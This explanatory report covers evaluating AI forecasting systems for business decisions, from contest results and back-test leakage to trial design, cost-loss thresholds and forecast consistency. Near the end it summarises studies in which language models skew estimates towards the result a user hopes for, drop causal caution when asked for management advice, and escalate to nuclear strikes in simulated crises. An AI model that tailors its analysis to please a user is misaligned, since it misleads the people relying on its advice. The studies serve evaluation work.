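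The AI win in the Metaculus Cup of September 2026 was the first in that tournament, and a third AI system came fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, according to the Hindustan Times. A large budget is therefore poor evidence that a supplier's forecasts are better.

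One win in the Cup isn't strong evidence either. Each season has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten warns that luck plays a large part. Preseen's system came third in spring and missed the top five in summer. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and de Neufville compares such wins to exhibition results. FutureEval is better evidence because it compares AI with a defined group of people on the same questions. The Cup does make it less likely that the FutureEval result was a fluke.

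### What the contests do not test

Forecasts in the Cup extend about four months ahead, and the spring FutureEval questions resolved within five. That is long enough for deciding where to send the June sailings but too short for deciding whether to buy ships suited to the longer route, which depends on the next ten years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement probably still has an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

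Contests are also weak tests of forecasts for rare events. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, according to Dominus. A forecaster can do well on these by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The Brier score also barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%.

A system with a good average score can still forecast badly on some subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI every year. Its examples include a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past, which may work badly in a field that is changing so fast. Forecasts about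 shipping might have the same problem if a new weapon made old stand-offs a poor guide to the next one.

The shipping company's own questions may depend on facts that never reach the news, such as whether a port agent has begun hiring temporary crane drivers. They are also often conditional, and the manager may want to know, for example, how likely a closure is if insurers double their rates. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

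None of the contests scores advice, which depends on the assumed costs as well as the forecast. The company can test the advice separately by giving the system invented cases with stated probabilities and costs, then checking whether its recommendations follow from them. This test takes a day because there are no outcomes to wait for.

### How back-tests mislead

Suppliers often offer a back-test, which tests the model on past events whose outcomes are known. It produces hundreds of results in an afternoon, whereas a live contest takes months. AI developers can also rerun the same questions as often as they like to find mistakes, because a bot doesn't remember its last attempt. But if they try fifty versions and advertise the best, some of its lead will be due to luck on those questions.

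The more serious problem is that a language model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to forecast, such as the outbreak of a war. Telling the model to ignore that outcome doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore an outcome in their training data and models whose training data didn't include it.

Outcomes can also leak through search. A search engine may give the wrong date for a page, or a newspaper may update an old article. Suppose a system in a back-test has to forecast, as of 1 June, whether the strait will close. It finds an article from May, but the page now links to a later story headlined "Tankers queue as strait stays shut". The system can then answer correctly without any skill at forecasting.

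Even rare leaks can affect many questions in a back-test. Alur and colleagues, whose AIA Forecaster scored slightly better than superforecasters in a back-test, estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. If a system reads 50 results for a question and leaks occur at random, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9835⁵⁰, or about 56%. The share of questions affected is probably lower, because many leaks would be too vague to give the answer away and real leaks probably cluster on a few questions.

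In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their language-model forecaster beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The forecaster's score before recalibration was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's, and they didn't recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi then tested the system on other questions and couldn't reproduce the result. Critics also suspected that wrongly dated search results had revealed outcomes to the forecaster.

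Suppliers can run a stricter back-test that uses only events that happened after the model's training ended and only articles saved at the time. A buyer should ask for the training date and the saved articles, and ask who chose the cases.

The risk-data company Verisk claims that its model would have given Iran a 66% chance of war. The example is impressive because people already know that war came. To judge the model, a buyer needs a list of every other country it scored as highly over the same period, including those where no war followed.

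Suppose the model gave 15 countries, including Iran, a 66% chance of war. If ten of them went to war, the model was well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22 on these forecasts. If only Iran did, the model raised 14 false alarms and scored 0.41, much worse than answering 50% each time. The Iran figure would be the same in both cases. By itself, that one correct forecast favours a model that gave 66% over one that gave 33% by only two to one. The buyer should also ask how Verisk defined war, what period the 66% covered, and what probability the model gave Iran in earlier years without a war.

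### The Epic sepsis model

Even figures that a supplier reports honestly may not hold for a particular customer. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to American hospitals, built a model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

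A Michigan study measured how often Epic's model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random scores would do this 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the study found 63%. At the alert level the study examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

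The study covered one hospital system and an older type of model, so its numbers don't transfer to a language-model forecaster. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that the cause of the problem may not apply to language models either. A model trained on one group of patients will get worse when the patients change, but a general language model isn't trained on any particular group. They still expect language models to behave differently in different places, in ways that are hard to predict. The Michigan hospital could detect the problem only because it had its own records of who developed sepsis. A shipping company needs similar records of closures, strikes and delays.

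### How many forecasts a buyer needs

Suppose a system gives 10% to a certain kind of event, and the buyer worries that the true figure is 20%. If the action threshold, the probability above which acting has the lower expected cost, lies between the two, the company would hold back when it should act. The number of resolved forecasts that it needs in order to find out is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

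Here p₀ is the system's figure and p₁ is the true figure the buyer is worried about. The constant 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate system to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a system that gives p₀ when the true figure is p₁. With 10% and 20%, the bracket comes to (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1, or 8.3, and its square is about 69. About seven of the 69 events will happen if the system is right, and about 14 if the true figure is 20%. Twelve or more would be good evidence that the system is understating the risk.

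Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 790 forecasts. Over that many forecasts, a buyer would expect eight events if the system's 1% forecast is right and 16 if the true rate is 2%, which is close to the numbers in the first example. Both tests need about the same number of events, but rarer events take longer to accumulate. A company that asks one such question a week would need 16 months for the first test and 15 years for the second.

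Both figures assume that the events are independent, but a single war can close a strait, raise insurance rates and delay ships at five ports. If questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 69 forecasts are equivalent to 23 independent ones. Asking about the same closure every morning for two months adds very little information.

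No company can gather enough outcomes by itself to test forecasts of rare disasters. A company can pool results with other customers, or test the system on more frequent events that tend to precede disasters, such as short closures and warning shots. Success on these events would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the system can tell a 1% risk of losing a ship from a 2% risk.

### Running a trial

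A trial can show within months whether a system makes gross errors and whether it adds anything to what the company already knows. The shipping company could run one like this:

1. Before the trial starts, the operations manager writes down the questions, the dates on which they close and the source that will settle each one. She includes quiet places as well as those in the news.
2. The supplier fixes the version of the system, or agrees to report every change.
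3. The system forecasts at set times, such as nine o'clock each Monday, and an employee stores the answers where nobody can edit them. This prevents anyone from later picking the best of several changing figures.
4. Planners record their own forecasts before they see the system's.
5. The company carries on as it would have done without the system.
6. When the questions resolve, somebody who doesn't work for the supplier scores everyone.

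The fifth step keeps a bad system from doing damage and stops the system's forecasts from changing the events the trial is measuring. But it also creates a problem if the system gives a high probability of something that could endanger a crew. The company should agree beforehand that one named person will see such warnings and may act on them. That person then notes which forecasts they used, so the scorer can treat them separately.

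The company should compare the system's score with those of simple forecasting methods. In the earlier example, one in eight stand-offs over the strait ended in closure, so a planner with no other information could answer 12.5% every time. If one in eight of the trial's events happens, this method gets a Brier score of 0.109. That score takes no skill, but a supplier could make it sound excellent by comparing it with the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Where a market price exists, the company should score that as a forecast too.

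The company should compare scores question by question, because all the forecasts cover the same questions, easy and hard. Suppose the system beats the 12.5% method by an average of 0.010 over 80 questions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.09. The standard error of that average is 0.09 / √80, also about 0.010. An advantage of one standard error could easily be luck, so the company should extend the trial before it pays for a long contract.

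The overall average can also hide poor performance on the forecasts that matter most. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, and 90 are about remote possibilities that it puts at 1% and that don't happen. On the other ten, the probability is close to the company's action threshold, and the system does no better than if it had always answered 50%. Its average Brier score is 0.025, which looks very good, but it was no help on the only ten questions where its answer could have changed a route. The company should score the forecasts near its threshold separately. It should also list the cases where the system and the planners fell on opposite sides of the threshold, and check what happened in each. There will be few of these, so the list is more useful for finding mistakes than for deciding whether the system or the planners forecast better.

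### Monitoring after adoption

A year after a system passes its trial, the company may be using a different version. Kellogg and colleagues note that hospitals may not know when a supplier updates the model underneath a product. Even changing a model's settings can have a large effect. In the spring FutureEval contest, Metaculus ran one bot on GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting, which scored 11.3, and another with the standard setting, which scored 4.6. The bot with the higher setting scored better in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared this way. A supplier that lowered the setting to save money could make the product's forecasts worse without changing the model's name.

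The company should test again after every change to the model, its settings or its sources of news. It is safer to run the old and new versions side by side for some weeks on questions that are still open than to reuse the trial questions, since a newer model may have learned their outcomes in training. During those weeks, staff should act only on the old version's forecasts. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, the company should put the new one through another trial.

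Staff should also count missed events and false alarms. A missed event is one that happened after the system put it below the action threshold, or that nobody asked about. Events nobody asked about won't appear in the system's records, so somebody has to compile a list of disruptions from port logs and customer complaints. A false alarm is a forecast above the threshold for an event that didn't happen. Many false alarms don't indicate a fault. If the company reroutes ships when the chance of a strait closing reaches 30%, the strait should stay open after about seven in ten of a well-calibrated system's 30% forecasts. Staff should compare the number of false alarms with the number the forecasts imply, and leave out cases where the response may have prevented the event.

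Any one use of the system may produce too few errors to show a pattern. Kellogg and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Each kind occasionally omits information, and staff don't discover that all the omissions come from very long records until they pool the errors. Similarly, the shipping company might find that its wrong forecasts about strikes, storms and closures all relied on badly translated local news.

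The company should decide what would make it suspend the system before anything goes wrong. Once planners depend on it, they will find reasons to excuse each failure. The rules could be as simple as these:

| What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| The supplier changed the system without notice | Treat its forecasts as trial forecasts until a new test is complete |
| Of 69 independent events given about 10%, 12 or more happened | Stop using it for that kind of event |
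| It treated an open question as settled, or confused units | Withdraw the forecast and check others for the same mistake |
| Its news search stopped working | Go back to base rates and planners' forecasts until it works |

The second rule needs a fixed review date. If the company ran a fresh test every month, and each test had a 5% chance of failing a good system, that system would have a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year.

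One person should have the authority to suspend the system, and another should be responsible for finding out what went wrong. Planners also have to be able to work without it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, because a hospital whose staff have lost the skill will find it hard to switch off a failing model. At the shipping company, planners could make their own forecasts for one week in every month. Those forecasts would also give the company an up-to-date human baseline, so that it doesn't compare a new system with its planners' performance from two years earlier.

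## Turning a probability into a recommended action

On 1 June the shipping company's system gives a 30% chance that the strait will close. Sending the June sailings by the longer route would cost $2 million in fuel and time. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the company would lose in a closure if the ships kept to their usual route. The manager estimates this loss at $10 million, mostly from penalties owed to the factory's owner and income lost while ships wait. Rerouting would prevent about 80% of it, because a few ships will already be in port beyond the strait when the order goes out.

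### The action threshold

Call the cost of the response C, the loss L, the share of the loss that the response prevents e, and the probability p. If the company does nothing, its expected cost, meaning the average over many cases like this one, is pL. If it reroutes, it pays C for certain and still suffers the rest of the loss when the strait closes, so its expected cost is C + p(1 − e)L. Rerouting is cheaper when:

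C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL. The company should therefore act when:

p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. For the shipping company it is 2 / (0.8 × 10), or 25%.

| Forecast | Expected cost of rerouting | Expected cost of the usual route | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2m + 0.3 × $2m = $2.6m | 0.3 × $10m = $3.0m | Reroute |
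| 20% | $2m + 0.2 × $2m = $2.4m | 0.2 × $10m = $2.0m | Usual route |

The $2.6 million cost of rerouting is an average. If the company reroutes, it pays $2 million when the strait stays open and $4 million when it closes. If it keeps to the usual route, it pays nothing when the strait stays open and $10 million when it closes. With a 30% chance of closure, the strait will usually stay open, and the $2 million spent on rerouting will then look wasted. A director who judges the manager by those outcomes will teach her to keep to the usual route, which costs more on average.

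The gap between the two expected costs is eL × (p − threshold), so each percentage point between the forecast and the threshold adds $80,000 to the gap for this company. At 26%, her choice of route hardly matters. The formula also assumes that she decides once, with no option to wait for news or turn the ships round, and that rerouting doesn't change the chance of a closure.

### The rule's origin in weather forecasting

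Meteorologists worked out a simpler version in the 1950s. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains that acting costs C whatever the weather, while not acting costs L if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Thompson and Brier showed in 1955 that a person who faces this choice repeatedly does best in the long run by acting whenever the event's probability, p, exceeds C/L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the probability is above 10%.

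In a talk for The Weather Company, then part of IBM, Williams (2018) applied the rule to a farmer deciding whether to protect a crop from frost. Protection costs $1,000, losing the crop costs $10,000, and the chance of frost is 20%. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of $2,000, twice the cost of protection. A forecaster who had to answer yes or no would say there will be no frost, which is probably true but would lead the farmer to the option with the higher expected cost.

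The simpler rule assumes that protection works completely. That assumption may be close enough for a covered crop, but the rule would give the shipping company a threshold of 20% instead of 25%. At a forecast of 22%, the company would reroute at an expected cost of $2.44 million, compared with $2.2 million for the usual route.

The same arithmetic shows the most a forecasting system could be worth, which the company can compare with a supplier's price. Without a system, the company knows only that one in eight earlier stand-offs ended in a closure. Never rerouting would cost it an average of $1.25 million per stand-off, and always rerouting would cost $2.25 million. With perfect forecasts, it would reroute only for real closures, at an average cost of 0.125 × $4 million, or $0.5 million. Even a perfect system would therefore save at most $750,000 per stand-off, and a real one will save less.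 CAWCR notes that, in the simpler model, forecasts are worth most to users whose ratio of cost to loss equals the event's usual frequency. A user whose ratio is far above or below that frequency would take the same action under almost any forecast.

### How a wrong cost changes the advice

The recommendation depends on C, L and e as much as on the forecast. In the table below, the forecast is right but the company has misjudged one of the other numbers.

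| True value | Threshold | Best choice at 30% | Best choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as assumed | 25% | Reroute | Usual route |
| L is $7m, not $10m | 36% | Usual route | Usual route |
| L is $15m, not $10m | 17% | Reroute | Reroute |
| e is 60%, not 80% | 33% | Usual route | Usual route |
| C is $2.6m, not $2m | 32.5% | Usual route | Usual route |

If the other numbers are right, the advice to reroute at a forecast of 30% holds as long as L is above $8.3 million. A company could easily misjudge a loss by that much. It can look up the penalties in its contracts, but it has to estimate the cost of losing the factory's business next year. The furniture shipper from earlier might lose only $3 million in a closure because its customers can wait. If its other numbers were the same, its threshold would be 83%, so it should ignore almost any warning about the strait.

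Companies tend to check these numbers less than they check the forecasts. Staff can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but they learn the true loss only if the strait closes while the ships are on the usual route. It is therefore worth recording which part of L comes from contracts and which is a guess.

### Several possible responses

Managers often prefer a compromise, such as rerouting half the ships. If the ships are alike, this costs $1 million and prevents 40% of the loss. At a 30% probability, its expected cost is $2.8 million, halfway between the expected costs of rerouting every ship and rerouting none. Rerouting half is not the cheapest option at any probability, but a company might choose it to limit the worst case.

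A partial response is more useful when the ships differ. Suppose a few of them carried most of the urgent cargo, so that spending $1 million on those ships alone prevented 60% of the loss. To find the best option, the company would list the responses from cheapest to most expensive and move from response 1 to response 2 when:

p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((e₂ − e₁)L)

If some ships were more urgent than others, the company would keep them all on the usual route when the probability was below 17%, reroute only the urgent ones between 17% and 50%, and reroute all of them above 50%. If it considered only rerouting all or none, it would reroute every ship at 30%, which would cost $0.4 million more than rerouting only the urgent ones. The company's ships are in fact alike, so it only has to choose between all and none, and the threshold stays at 25%.

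Events can also vary in severity. To account for this, Williams described a method that uses a set of equally likely scenarios instead of a single probability. In his example, an electricity company considers 100 scenarios, and demand exceeds generating capacity in ten of them. The company calculates each possible action's average cost across all the scenarios. It then picks the action with the lowest average cost among those that keep the risk of a blackout well below 1%.

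### Losses a company could not survive

That limit on blackouts is needed because a low average expense doesn't rule out a disaster. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson says the cost-loss rule assumes that the user can put the consequences into numbers and cares only about the average expense over the long term. The second assumption fails for a company that a single loss could bankrupt, since it might not survive long enough for its losses to average out. Course notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that the probability of a catastrophe may fall below a client's threshold for acting even when the catastrophe would ruin the client.

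Richardson's remedy is to replace money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding. Suppose a rival has the same costs as the shipping company but only $12 million in reserve. Its directors measure utility by the logarithm of what is left, so that losing half the reserve is equally bad whatever its size. On the usual route they end up with $12 million or $2 million. On the longer route they end up with $10 million or $8 million. The two routes are equally good when:

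(1 − p) ln 12 + p ln 2 = (1 − p) ln 10 + p ln 8

This gives a threshold of about 12%, less than half the plain rule's 25%. With $100 million in reserve, the threshold would be about 24%, so a large company can use the plain rule for a loss of this size.

Few boards will agree on a utility function. A limit like Williams's, such as "no option with more than a 1% chance of ruin", is easier to explain, but the company can't test that probability because telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk takes hundreds of forecasts. It is probably safer to rule out any option that could end the company under a plausible closure, and to apply the cost-loss rule to the rest.

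### Losses that fall on others

The $10 million includes only the company's losses. Suppose a closure would also cost the factory $6 million that its contract doesn't let it recover. If rerouting would prevent 80% of that loss too, including it would lower the threshold to about 16%. At a forecast of 20%, the usual route would be cheaper for the company, even though the longer route would be cheaper for the company and the factory together.

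A company can reasonably leave out some of these losses, such as the factory's, because the factory signed the contract and could have bought insurance. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the crews, who have little say in the route. The company could set a level of danger above which no ship sails, whatever the saving, and apply the same level to storms on the longer route. A government has less excuse for leaving out anyone's losses, because protecting people from them is much of the reason it issues warnings.

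The cost of acting may fall on others too. When a city issues a flood alert, residents lose a day's wages, while officials lose almost nothing. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* models a warning that only a share q of people obey. Issuing the warning has an expected cost of qC + (1 − q)pL, against pL without it. If q is fixed, it cancels out of the comparison, and the probability threshold for warning is still C/L. But if false alarms make people less likely to obey the next warning, q depends on the threshold, and the city should set it somewhat higher.

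### Who should set the costs

The University of Utah notes advise forecasters to discuss the losses with the client and then supply accurate probabilities. This division of work also suits AI systems. The supplier doesn't know what the factory's contract says or how much danger the crews have accepted. A supplier who picks L also has a reason to pick a high figure, because customers will remember a closure the system missed much longer than the fuel they burned on a false alarm.

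Setting C and L means choosing whose losses count and how much risk to accept, so the people who will have to defend those choices should make them. At the shipping company, the finance director could supply C, the operations manager could estimate e, and the board could approve L and the limit on danger to crews. In a government department, a minister or senior official should approve the figures and, where security allows, publish them.

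A supplier that serves fifty shipping lines may know better than any of them what share of a loss rerouting prevents. It can suggest a figure, which the customer accepts or changes, recording who made the decision and when.

A system that returns only "reroute" hides all of this. The manager can't tell whether the forecast was 26% or 90%, so she doesn't know how much new evidence it would take to change the advice. She also can't redo the calculation if fuel prices rise, or use the result for another ship with a different cargo.

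### Advice from language models

A language model will answer "should we reroute?" even without these numbers. Its answer still implies a threshold for acting, and researchers have found that factors that should be irrelevant can change it.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, on a standard stock-control problem. A shop must order goods before it knows the demand, and unsold goods are worthless. Each unit sells for 12 francs, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If a unit costs 3 francs, each additional unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 3/12, or 25%, which is the cost-loss rule again. The best order is therefore 225 units, or 75 if a unit costs 9 francs.

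Each model placed orders for 15 rounds and learned the actual demand after each one. With the expensive goods, GPT-4 ordered 175 units on average, 100 too many, while people in an earlier experiment had ordered 134. With the cheap goods, GPT-4 did slightly better than people, ordering 182 units to their 177.

The models also chased demand: they moved each order towards the last round's demand, although that gave no information about the next round. After the quarter of rounds in which orders missed demand by the most, GPT-4o did this between 83% and 100% of the time. People did it between 17% and 38% of the time and mostly left their orders unchanged. The measure is imperfect because it records only the direction of a change. A model that has ordered 175 units when it should order 75 ought to cut its order, but after a round of low demand that correction counts as chasing.

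Giving the models the formula helped GPT-4o come close to the best order at once, but in one condition GPT-4's orders got worse over the rounds. Some models calculated the right quantity and then changed it, often giving "balance" as the reason. Newer models may well do better, but a company doesn't need to test them, because a spreadsheet can apply the formula without adjusting the answer.

More recent models can let helpfulness override caution about cause and effect, a problem that a spreadsheet can't fix. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gave four of them, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six business cases in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. In one case, a firm's staff wrote reports 40% faster after it adopted AI, but the firm had also changed its workflow. One prompt asked for an academic analysis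 of cause and effect, and the other asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. Each model answered both prompts ten times for each case, giving 480 responses.

Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as the change in workflow. Between 91.7% and 100% of each model's responses were cautious under the academic prompt, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% under the management prompt. Almost all the cautious management responses came from the one case where the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five cases, where the user wanted a proposal or help presenting one, only one response in 200 was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference between cases only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

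The academic prompt included an explicit question about causes, so part of the gap shows only that models discuss causes when asked to. The cases also covered a single subject, the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of those scores by hand and agreed with 90%. The result is still a concern for managers, who will usually ask what to do rather than ask about causes. Any estimate of e, the share of the loss that rerouting prevents, is a claim about cause and effect, and a model may give one without warning that the evidence is weak. A simple follow-up prompt can partly fix this. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, between 73% and 100% of each model's responses were cautious.

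The result a user hopes for can also change a model's analysis. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created data on 50 imaginary hospitals, some of which merged. They built the price rises into the data, so they knew the right answer was an average rise of about 4% by the end of the period. They asked 14 models to determine the effect of the mergers, to show that prices had risen, or to show that prices had not risen. They collected 2,160 responses across this data and a second version that relabelled the hospitals as shops.

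The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often shifted most when the user wanted to show no rise. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates. A junior analyst might also have obliged, since "I want to show" is close to an instruction, but she would probably know that she was adjusting the estimate to suit the request. A manager who reads only the result can't see that her request lowered the estimate. Fourteen models are too few to establish that better models are generally easier to sway, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a more capable model will resist.

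The shipping company could word each question neutrally and ask it before anyone tells the system which route the board prefers. For an expensive decision, it could also ask once for the case for rerouting and once for the case against. If the estimated loss differs between the two answers, the staff should find the figure themselves.

### Simulated military crises

Outsiders can't test military advice from language models in a real crisis, so researchers use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and privately chose an action that could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

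Each model played 14 sides. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes (limited strikes with smaller weapons) in 86% of them, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents escalated a less extreme choice.

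Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. The sample is small, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A company could test for this effect by giving its system the same case with and without "we must decide by six o'clock" and checking whether the advice changes.

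*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested advice more directly. Researchers from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a course of action from a fixed list. They varied the country and the wording, gave each model every prompt five times, and collected about 380,000 responses. In crisis scenarios, the options were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

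When a model answered the same crisis prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of the prompts and Gemini for 13%. The order of the options was shuffled each time but had little effect in the crisis scenarios, so most of the variation probably came from the models' ordinary randomness. An official who asked only once would see a confident recommendation, with no sign that another run might contradict it.

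Consistent advice wasn't always more restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its responses. Every model recommended threats much more often than use. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

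These experiments can compare models under the same conditions and show when a model's advice changes but shouldn't, such as between identical prompts. They can't show how often deployed systems give dangerous advice, because those systems have their own instructions, documents and tools, and officers question what they propose. Payne's models played leaders trying to win a game, which is a different task from advising a leader. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether experts would agree more often. Their fixed list also left out options such as private talks with the other side. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses.

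Anyone who deploys such a system can repeat the test on the complete product. The shipping company could submit the same file five times and record the recommendations. If three runs recommend rerouting and two don't, the manager should find out which number differed between the runs rather than follow the majority. If it was the forecast, she can average the five forecasts. If it was the assumed loss, the system was estimating a figure that the company should have supplied.

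### A form of advice that people can check

Most of these problems are easier to spot when the system has to fill in a fixed form. For the shipping company on 1 June, the form might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Merchant traffic through the strait stops for at least seven days in a row |
| Date | Starting before 1 July |
| Probability | 30%, as of 1 June |
| Costs assumed | Rerouting costs $2m. A closure costs $10m. Rerouting prevents 80% of that. Approved by the board in May |
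| Threshold | 25% |
| Advice | Send all June sailings by the longer route, at an expected cost of $2.6m |
| Runner-up | Reroute half the ships, at $2.8m. The usual route would cost $3.0m |
| What would change the advice | A forecast below 25%, a closure loss below $8.3m, or a rerouting cost above $2.4m. If the report of naval movements is false, the forecast falls to 12.5% |

The language model should fill in only some of the rows. It can research the probability, suggest responses nobody had thought of and list the evidence that would change the forecast. The costs should come from the company's file, and ordinary software should calculate the threshold and the expected costs. If the model argues in writing for a different option from the one the calculation supports, the manager should see both. The model may have found a cost that the company left out, or its answer may be biased towards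 what she seems to prefer.

After 1 July, staff can check part of the form by giving the forecast a Brier score and comparing the $2 million with the fuel bills. If the company rerouted its ships, the $10 million will remain an estimate, even if the strait closed. The best evidence on that figure may come from a competitor that kept to the usual route.

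## Acting on an estimate that keeps changing

The form the manager reads on 1 June gives a 30% chance that the strait will close. On 2 June the system will process another day's news, and the figure will probably change. The calculation behind the 25% threshold assumes that she decides once, from one estimate, but she gets a new estimate every morning. She has to judge which changes should alter the plan and how long she can safely wait for a better estimate.

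### How a sound forecast moves

Suppose the two governments hold talks tonight. If the talks fail, the forecast will rise to 60%, and if they succeed, it will fall to 10%. The system gives the talks a 40% chance of failing. The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts is then:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts equals today's forecast, as it should. If that average were 40%, the system would already have reason to forecast 40% today. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. In this example a fall is more likely than a rise, but the rise would be larger, so the two balance.

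The property holds only if the event and its date stay fixed as more information arrives. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) uses it to check models that predict the winners of basketball games. A model can fail the check even if nobody knows the right probability at any point in the game.

A sound forecast also has a limit on how much it moves on average. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, where the outcome is most in doubt, and zero at 0% and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that the expected squared movement of a sound forecast equals the expected fall in this quantity:

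E[(p₂ − p₁)²] = p₁(1 − p₁) − E[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is today's forecast, p₂ is tomorrow's, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Because p₂ equals p₁ on average, both sides equal E[p₂²] − p₁². In the talks example, the squared movement will be 0.09 or 0.04, which averages 0.06. Uncertainty is 0.21 today and will be 0.24 or 0.09 tomorrow, which averages 0.15, so it also falls by 0.06 on average.

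Uncertainty reaches zero once everyone knows the outcome, so a forecast that starts at 30% should have a total squared movement of 0.21 on average over its whole life, whether the news comes all at once or in small pieces. Squaring gives large changes much more weight. A single change of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the total, while twenty changes of one point add 0.002.

If a forecast leaves out available information, other people can predict its changes. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares an official American temperature forecast, updated hourly, with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. When the two disagreed, the official forecast moved towards the market about four times as far as the market moved towards it, and traders learned little from the updates. The shipping company could run a similar check on its own system.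 If its forecast regularly rises the day after insurers raise their rates, the system is using those rates too late or giving them too little weight.

### A series that moves too much

Suppose that in an earlier stand-off the system gave six forecasts of the same closure on successive mornings.

| Morning | Forecast | Squared change | p(1 − p) | Advice at a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | | 0.1716 | Usual route |
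| 2 | 31% | 0.0081 | 0.2139 | Reroute |
| 3 | 19% | 0.0144 | 0.1539 | Usual route |
| 4 | 28% | 0.0081 | 0.2016 | Reroute |
| 5 | 18% | 0.0100 | 0.1476 | Usual route |
| 6 | 27% | 0.0081 | 0.1971 | Reroute |

The squared changes add up to 0.0487. In a sound forecast, uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), should on average fall by about the same amount. Here it rose by 0.0255, so the system was less certain after five large changes than when it started.

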